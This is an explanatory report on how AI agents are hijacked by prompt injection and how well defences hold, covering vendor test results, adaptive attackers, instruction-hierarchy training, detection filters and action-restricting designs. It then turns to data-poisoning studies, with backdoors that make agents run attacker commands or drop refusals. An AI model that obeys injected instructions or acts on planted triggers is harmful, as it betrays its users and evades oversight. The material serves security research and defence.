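A model that is nearly immune to prompt injection in one setting can be weak in another. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when the model worked as a coding agent. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in the later Opus 5 card, so they probably show the share of scenarios broken at least once.

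A likely reason for the contrast is that the attacks arrive in different forms. A coding agent mostly reads text returned by tools and marked as tool output. An agent that operates a screen receives an image that shows the user's own windows alongside a stranger's message, and it has to work out from the layout who wrote each piece of text. It can also do harm in more ways, since it can click on anything the user could.

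Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on three surfaces, the settings in which an agent encounters outside content. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

| Surface | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
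| Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. They helped a good deal in coding and much less in computer use. In the browser tests, Anthropic used its auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. With Opus 4.8, this combination reduced the number of broken scenarios from 81 to one. The tests differ too much to prove that the classifier was responsible, but the result fits the theoretical case for controls on an agent's actions.

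The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents meet, the model could still be vulnerable in up to about 2.3% of such situations, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's tables also don't show how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked, whereas AgentDojo's utility score reflects how well an agent still completes legitimate tasks.

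The figures without safeguards are more relevant to other companies that build a browser agent on the model and may not have equivalent protection. They don't describe what users of Anthropic's own browser products face, because the tests ran in Claude Cowork, an app that always has at least the probes switched on. Anthropic also chose the environments so that the agent always sees the attack. The rates therefore apply only after exposure, and many real agents would never open a page containing an attack.

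IPI scores did not predict the browser results. Mythos 5 came second on IPI, yet without safeguards it failed on 29.7% of browser attempts, almost as many as Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was slightly behind Opus 4.8 on IPI but had the lowest failure rate in the browser, at 0.93%. Extended thinking had no consistent effect. It lowered Opus 4.8's failure rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without (17.8%). A firm choosing a browser agent should therefore look at browser tests run with the exact settings it plans to use.

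### Fixed attacks and attackers that learn

A benchmark such as IPI runs the same attacks against every model. This makes the comparison fair and repeatable, but the attacks become outdated as developers learn from earlier contests. A model can become good at recognising known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give "a false sense of security".

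In the coding tests, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in February. In the July comparison, attacks on Opus 4.8, a later model in the same line, succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios when it ran without thinking. The test had probably become harder, because Gray Swan keeps improving its automated attacker, Shade, which combines search with reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. The newer model could instead have been worse, but that is less likely. A score of zero is therefore best read together with the date and version of the attacker.

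Shade is closer to a real attacker than a fixed list of attacks is. For computer use, Anthropic had it refine its attacks against the test scenarios. For coding, Shade had trained on the same scenarios with an earlier set of models, and then applied what it had learned to the new ones. The coding method measures how well old attacks carry over to new models, so it could miss a weakness that only Opus 5 has. Researchers who adapt their attacks to a published defence often achieve much higher success rates than its designers did.

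OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against an opponent that is also learning. The company uses it to find weaknesses before release and train them away. An attacker that improves with the models stays useful longer than a fixed list of attacks. However, if a company keeps its attacker private, outsiders can't run it on other companies' models, and a falling success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the attacker was.

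Human attackers remain a useful check on both. Anthropic used to report results from a live bug bounty, which pays participants for successful attacks on its newest model, but the bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when that model's card came out.

### Who tests and who publishes

Most of these figures come from companies with a stake in the results. Anthropic designed the browser test, ran it on its own models and published the result. The indirect injection contest was more independent because its sponsors included a government institute, but the others were developers, and some of the researchers who reported its results work for companies whose models were attacked. Shuffling the models' names limits participants' bias, but not bias in the later choices of which attacks to keep and which charts to publish.

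However, Anthropic has published unflattering results about its own models, including the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and the regression in Opus 5.5. Its competitors disclose less. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how the risk grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test of connectors (links to outside services) against known attacks. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta published AgentDojo results for its open-weight Llama models.

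The lack of published results of this kind doesn't show whether a model is safe, but it leaves buyers to rely on outsiders, or on one developer's tests of another's product, as with the IPI figures for GPT-5.6. Outside tests can reveal a lot. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo attacked GPT-5.2 with jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% over several turns. OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent measure of persistence. Unlike a developer, however, Promptfoo has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

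Uneven disclosure also puts the companies that disclose at a disadvantage. VentureBeat's headline on Opus 4.8 was about a browser agent that attackers hijacked 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. A developer that doesn't run such a test, or doesn't publish the result, avoids such headlines. Common tests would reduce this problem. Gray Swan has opened a three-week public bug bounty on indirect injection, sponsored by several developers. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, its targets are production agents, including the software around the model.

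## Tests of defences

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences that can be added to an existing model, and reported attack success rates near zero for many of them. Most of those rates came from tests against fixed lists of known attacks, and they rose sharply once attackers could adapt to the defence. Designs that limit what a hijacked model can do have held up better so far, but they have faced fewer tests with adaptive attackers and often stop the agent from finishing legitimate work.

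### Marking and repeating trusted text

The defences that need the least computation change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted text from the rest, and tells the model to treat the two differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the office assistant would read the employee's request, the supplier's email and then the request again. In Wang and colleagues' trial of eight defences, such methods changed the running time by less than 6%.

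Neither method can force the model to ignore injected instructions, since the markers are just more tokens and the repeated request is only a reminder. An attacker can also present the malicious step as something the user's task requires, and repeating the request then gives the model another reason to take it.

Defences fail more often when documents are long. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a filter that removes suspicious passages, tested several defences on Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks on sandwiching succeeded 16% of the time with short documents and 40% with long ones. When the defence was a written reminder to ignore injected instructions, the rates were 61% and more than 97%. The researchers designed the attack to beat their own filter, so one designed to beat sandwiching might succeed more often.

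### Training models to rank instructions

A developer can instead train the model to treat instructions according to their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on an early version of OpenAI's ranking of developer, user and tool messages. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher ones, such as a customer's request that a car dealer's chatbot speak Spanish. To teach this, they split requests into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and rewarded the model for answering the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

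Training improved the model's resistance to system prompt extraction by 63% and to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although it included no jailbreaks. But it also made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests. This first version also treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. That works for a program that summarises web pages, but not for an office assistant when an employee asks it to follow the returns procedure in a supplier's email.

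*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), an academic defence, has only two ranks of input, the developer's prompt and the data. A small program in front of the model accepts them separately, joins them with reserved separator tokens and deletes any such tokens from the data, so an outsider can't forge the boundary. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to answer the original prompt correctly, using examples in which the data contained extra instructions. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. But GCG, which uses the model's weights to optimise a string of tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time against a Llama model, down from 97%.

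Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the training objective. A model can produce so many different answers that making the right one more likely does little to make a particular wrong one less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. A program takes an example from an ordinary training set and appends an instruction from another example to its data. The existing answer to the first instruction becomes the good answer, and the existing answer to the second becomes the bad one, so nobody has to label anything. Training then minimises

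−log σ( β log [π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π₀(bad)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1, controls how strongly the two ratios affect the result. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the expression equals log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad answer less likely, compared with the original model.

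On Llama 3 8B, the strongest optimised attack succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign, and SecAlign did not reduce the quality of ordinary answers. However, the attacks only had to make the model begin its answer with a fixed word, which is very different from making an agent leak a contract. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later tested both defences with attacks designed around the model's internal structure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that those attacks succeeded up to 85–95% of the time on prompts they had not been optimised for.

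This kind of training also relies on the application to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the training gives text with a privileged label more influence over the model. Better training on the hierarchy could therefore make a model more likely to obey an injection in a pasted email, because the pasted text carries the user's label.

Real organisations may need more ranks than models can handle. An office assistant might have to distinguish a director, a colleague, a regular supplier and an unknown website. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models with many ranks. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right only 42.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks.

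### Detection filters and false alarms

A developer can add a detection filter without retraining the main model. PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from Protect AI are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The application blocks or removes what they flag.

Other detectors rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key to repeat, followed by the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a dummy request to summarise the same material. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the material rather than the user. An attacker may evade MELON by finding text that takes effect only alongside the real request.

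Filters can also produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean items, and one item in 1,000 contains an injection. These numbers are invented, but few real filters are likely to do much better. Out of 100,000 items, the filter would catch 99 of the 100 injections and wrongly flag 999 clean items, so about 91% of the flagged items would be clean.

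| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean items | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All items | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. The filter is still useful, since it reduces the share of injections among the items that reach the model from one in 1,000 to about one in 99,000. But if the software deletes every flagged item, it destroys 999 clean ones. An employee who reviews the flagged items instead will find that about ten in every eleven are clean, and may soon start approving them without checking carefully. For half of the alarms to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of clean items. If only one item in 100,000 contained an injection, the original filter would be right in about one alarm out of 1,000.

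False alarms also add up within a single task. If the errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 clean items has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, so many of its tasks would fail even without an attacker.

The 99% figure also holds only if attackers keep using methods the filter recognises. If they adapt until it catches only 10% of their injections, the firm still gets 999 false alarms but only ten correct ones.

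### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the most influential test of defences against attackers who adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, some designed to stop injection and others jailbreaks. They objected that most developers had tested their defences on old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs and little computing power, whereas a real attacker chooses an attack after seeing the defence.

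The tests used four kinds of attacker, all of which repeated a cycle of proposing attack texts, scoring them, keeping the best and trying again. Gradient attacks use the model's weights to calculate which tokens to change. They proved unreliable and were used against only one defence. In the reinforcement learning attack, a model without safety training had five tries per session, and the scores from 32 sessions were used to update its weights. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising candidates and another model scored them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

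The table shows the search attack's results on AgentDojo against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without seven of the defences. Model Armor is Google's commercial filter. The median includes only scenarios where the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
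| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The other defences did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a form of training against jailbreaks, and 98% of the time against RPO, a protective prompt optimised automatically to resist jailbreaks. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy. Once the search program had a description of MELON, it succeeded 95% of the time on a Llama model.

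Fixed attacks never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Testing a new filter on that model with the fixed attacks would therefore have produced a perfect score whether or not the filter worked.

At least one human contestant succeeded in every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search program also attacked. The program succeeded in 69% of those 29. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

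Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not comparable across all twelve defences, because they followed each defence's original test where they could, with different tasks and models. They also gave the attackers generous budgets and a lot of feedback. For example, their search program could see how confident a filter was in each decision, which an outsider emailing the office assistant could not. But some of these filters are public, so an attacker could practise against a private copy before sending the first email. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so their results are a poor guide to how much effort a criminal would need.

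A defence that has been broken may still be useful. PIGuard more than tripled the median number of queries. In one contest challenge, 11.1% of attempts succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.4% when MELON protected it. But the contest was not a controlled comparison. In another challenge, attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), although the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

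The loss of usefulness is easier to establish. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each reduced the share of completed tasks from 74% to 39%, far more than would be expected from a false-alarm rate of 1%. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion, but it also stopped very few attacks.

### Replies and retests in 2026

Nasr and colleagues concluded from earlier work on image classifiers that training against a fixed set of attacks gives little protection, and that only training in which the attacks adapt to the model as it learns has produced real robustness. OpenAI has since tried adaptive training on language models. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on the instruction hierarchy, using an attacking model that tested its messages on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised them. Small programs graded the answers, because a model acting as judge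 could be fooled. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, such as refusing to reveal a password after being told it was not confidential.

Against human attackers who adapted to the model, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, a substantial gain, though about 12% of attacks still succeeded. The model lost some quality as a chatbot, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. OpenAI later used its automated attacker GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 on a much larger scale, though with less training on images and on attacks that take several turns.

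A smaller retest found the same pattern as Nasr and colleagues, but with lower attack success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small model. The success rate of the strongest attack averaged 21.7% across the defences when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they adapted. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had performed best against fixed attacks, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The rates may be lower than those Nasr and colleagues found because the attackers were weaker rather than because the defences were better.

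In November 2026, Google DeepMind retested whether newer models had solved the problem by themselves. By then, attacks collected from Gray Swan's contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from 16 agents working in eight teams. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Together they could make up to 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios.

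The attacker's goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a conversation about booking a tutor. A model might refuse a harmful request because it recognises the harm, even if it would follow the attacker's other instructions. Harmless goals remove that reason for refusing. A series of harmless steps can also add up to a harmful action.

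The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and in 66% with the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% and 10%, respectively. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1% of scenarios with the full budget.

These results depended heavily on which model did the attacking. When the attacking agents ran on weaker Gemini models, no attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 150 queries, but when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios. Stronger attacking models switched to promising strategies sooner and were better at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task. A model that resists every attack today could therefore become vulnerable as better attacking models become available.

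Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences in the main test, so its figures do not describe deployed products. They also ran a smaller test with those defences on, using AgentDojo, where the goals are harmful. With 25 queries and a weaker attacking model, the agents broke 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the main test, the same model resisted the attacks in only 1% of scenarios. The tests differ in too many ways to show how much each difference affected the results.

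*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model's prompt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in ordinary application code that examined each answer before the user received it. It let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits this task because the developer knows exactly which secrets to look for, whereas no list could cover every false statement or unwanted payment.

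*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) suggests that some defences survive adaptive attackers because they tend to depend on things an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. For example, rewording an email doesn't change the fact that it came from outside the company.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Several designs build on this idea and have software outside the model decide whether to allow an action. The simplest apply least privilege. Progent, for example, checks the name and inputs of every tool call against rules for the current task. While the office assistant is answering a supplier, the rules might allow it only to read invoices and write to that supplier. An injected instruction to email a contract to a stranger would then fail even if the model followed it.

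Other designs separate planning from reading. CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses two models. The first receives only the employee's request and turns it into a short program, such as "find the supplier's latest email, extract the invoice number, look it up and reply to the sender". The second reads the email and returns the invoice number, but it has no tools. An injection in the email might produce a wrong number, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the program is complete before the second model reads the email.

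In CaMeL, the software that runs the program also records each value's source and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call. A rule could require that confidential documents go only to people who already have access to them. FIDES, a similar system, labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. Tracking data this way addresses the confused deputy problem more directly than ordinary permissions do, because the software can take into account who supplied the data behind a request.

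On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the user tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who report these figures, note that developers have to rewrite an agent to adopt CaMeL but can add Progent to an existing one.

CaMeL's protection has gaps even if the software works perfectly. Its designers demonstrated two ways private information could leak without a forbidden tool call. For instance, if a program visits a web page only when a private document contains a certain word, the page's owner can tell from a visit that the document contains that word. CaMeL is also not designed to stop attacks that only affect the text a person reads, such as the false bank account in the document store.

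Tracking also depends on correct labels. Many designs assume that whatever the user types is trustworthy, so an injection in a pasted email defeats them, as it defeats the instruction hierarchy. FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### How well the restrictions hold up, and what they cost

Most of the security figures for these designs come from fixed attacks, which had also made earlier defences look strong. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because, in most of their scenarios, the plan did not depend on the untrusted text, so the attack was bound to fail. This supports the designs only for tasks whose steps can be planned in advance.

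Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. Progent's checks are ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the task proceeds. The adaptive attack therefore presented the malicious action as a routine step to get that model to permit it. The table shows averages over three runs with the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

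| AgentDojo setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but the test was weak. Disguising the instruction may also have made it less persuasive to the agent, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one in Slack. Narisetty and colleagues did not try attacks that use only permitted tools, which they say should be tested next.

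In the banking setting, Progent stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. In the workspace setting, where no attack had succeeded even without Progent, the agent completed about half as many tasks with it. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Defences lower completion rates most on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. In Wang and colleagues' trial of such tasks, an agent defended by Progent completed fewer than 30%. It took 79% of the undefended agent's time, but only because it often stopped early. MELON took almost twice as long as the undefended agent, and Task Shield, which uses another model to check that each action serves the user's request, took three times as long.

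Meta's "rule of two" is a simpler restriction that requires human approval only when a session combines all three conditions. The office assistant could read a supplier's email and look up the invoice, but it would have to leave its reply as a draft for the employee to send. Sending each draft would take the employee a few seconds, which is probably acceptable for ten replies a day but not for a thousand.

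CaMeL also asks the user for approval when untrusted text has to influence an important action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar because an email proposed it. Narisetty and colleagues object that an attacker can then deceive the user, and that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. Techniques that work on models may well work on people too. An attack that makes a payment look like a necessary part of the job will probably also convince a busy employee who sees only a request to confirm it. The employee would have a better chance of noticing the attack if the request showed where the account number came from and whether it matched the firm's records.

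## Experiments on data poisoning

The defences described so far act while a model is in use, but data poisoning happens earlier. The choice of data to poison determines what access an attacker needs and how long the effect lasts.

| Data poisoned | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The ability to publish on web pages that developers copy | Possibly the life of the model, unless later training weakens it |
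| Fine-tuning examples | A way to add examples, for instance as a contractor or the publisher of a dataset | Until clean training removes it or the developer goes back to an earlier copy |
| Preference data | Work as one of the people who compare a model's answers | As for fine-tuning |
| A document store | Permission to write to the store, or to a site it copies from | Until somebody corrects or deletes the passage |

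### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, which would make them harder to poison under this assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

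Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

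A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. For the 13-billion model that is 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned share is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The last column of the table shows how many such documents an attacker would need for a 0.1% share.

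| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of poisoned examples in a larger training set. If the pattern continues beyond 13 billion parameters, large models are easier to poison than small ones, because their developers collect text from more places while the attacker's task stays the same.

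The number of poisoned examples needed varies with training settings, however, so 250 is not a universal threshold. When the same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. The team found that adding clean data does little to protect a model, but their results don't establish how many documents would poison any particular product.

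### What later clean training does

Souly and colleagues also studied the effect of clean data that comes after the poison. They used another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after the trigger, and implanted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. When they continued training on clean text, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly.

Fine-tuning worked much faster. The researchers imitated safety training with up to 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, with German standing in for harmful output. This brought the success rate on Pythia to almost zero. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired its backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 of these examples reduced the success rate to below 30%. In a separate test on a Llama model, 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor that switched off refusals, even though none dealt with harmful requests.

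Commercial models go through a great deal of training after pretraining, so these results are as relevant to the danger as the finding about 250 documents. The paper states that it demonstrates no attack that survives realistic later training. But the simulated safety training targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. Real safety training has a similar advantage against a backdoor that produces harmful answers. It would have less of an advantage against a backdoor that makes a model recommend a particular company, since nobody would be training against that.

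The behaviours were also mild. An attacker could use gibberish to make a model useless on some subject, but not to leak data or help anyone commit a crime. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals shows up only once the model has learned to refuse, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text anyway.

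### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor is meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing, and followed it through the whole of training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then trained the models to act as agents that run commands on a computer, using clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

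The experiments used two kinds of trigger, and an attack counted as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries at the same prompt. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that the victim's own requests would contain, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to place in something the agent reads. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

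Clean training therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor planted in pretraining. But 0.1% of the pretraining data is about half a million documents here. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about as much text as the 250 that had been enough to make a model produce gibberish. The number of documents an attack needs may stay nearly constant as models grow but still be much larger for a harder behaviour.

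The poison also has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments posted on other people's websites. They simulated the process on stored copies of pages, to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters of an open training pipeline:

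0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which is feasible for a program that posts automatically. Getting half a million in would take more than 350 million pages. Even the lower figure may be an underestimate, because the planted comments averaged 38 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment were many times longer. The estimate is also based on one set of filters, and large developers may use others.

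Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept a larger share of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the reverse, with success rising from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. The planted behaviours were very different, and a general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a trigger that clean examples never contain. It is still unclear whether very large models are more or less likely to keep a backdoor.

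### Backdoors that switch off refusals

A backdoor can also serve as a permanent jailbreak. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who works as an annotator, comparing a model's answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker chooses the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains the trigger.

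Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the chatbot was harder, because the attacker neither writes nor grades the answers in that last stage of training. For Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, it took about 5% of the data, or 2,100 comparisons. Training for longer, or limiting the attack to one subject, reduced this to 3%. Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning this much data was probably impractical. They also made two assumptions that help the attacker, that nobody checked the annotators' work and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages.

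An attacker who can poison the fine-tuning data directly needs fewer examples. In one test by Souly and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It then answered 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all the harmful requests that did not. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

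Such backdoors do not work as cleanly in every model. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models by fine-tuning, usually with 10% of the examples poisoned. The table shows how many harmful requests each model answered with its strongest refusal backdoor.

| Model | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22% | 13% |
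| OLMo 3 7B | 64% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 0% |

Success has no simple relationship to size. The last column also matters to the attacker, because a model that answers 45% of harmful requests without the trigger would fail an ordinary safety test. *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in five older attacks on Llama 3 8B. The poisoned models answered about 70% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so the attacks had destroyed the safety training altogether instead of hiding the harmful behaviour behind the trigger.

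Fine-tuning can damage a model's guardrails even when the examples are harmless. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, substantially weakened the refusals of 16 models this way, including versions of GPT and Gemini. The effect did not depend on a trigger, so it was not a backdoor, and a firm that repeated its safety tests after fine-tuning would probably notice it.

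### Poisoned document stores

An attacker who poisons a document store doesn't have to affect any training. The best-known experiment is *PoisonedRAG* (2024) by Zou, Geng and colleagues. In their attack, a planted passage has to meet two conditions. The search step must retrieve it for the question the attacker has in mind, and the model must then base its answer on it. The chance of success is

P(retrieved) × P(believed, once retrieved)

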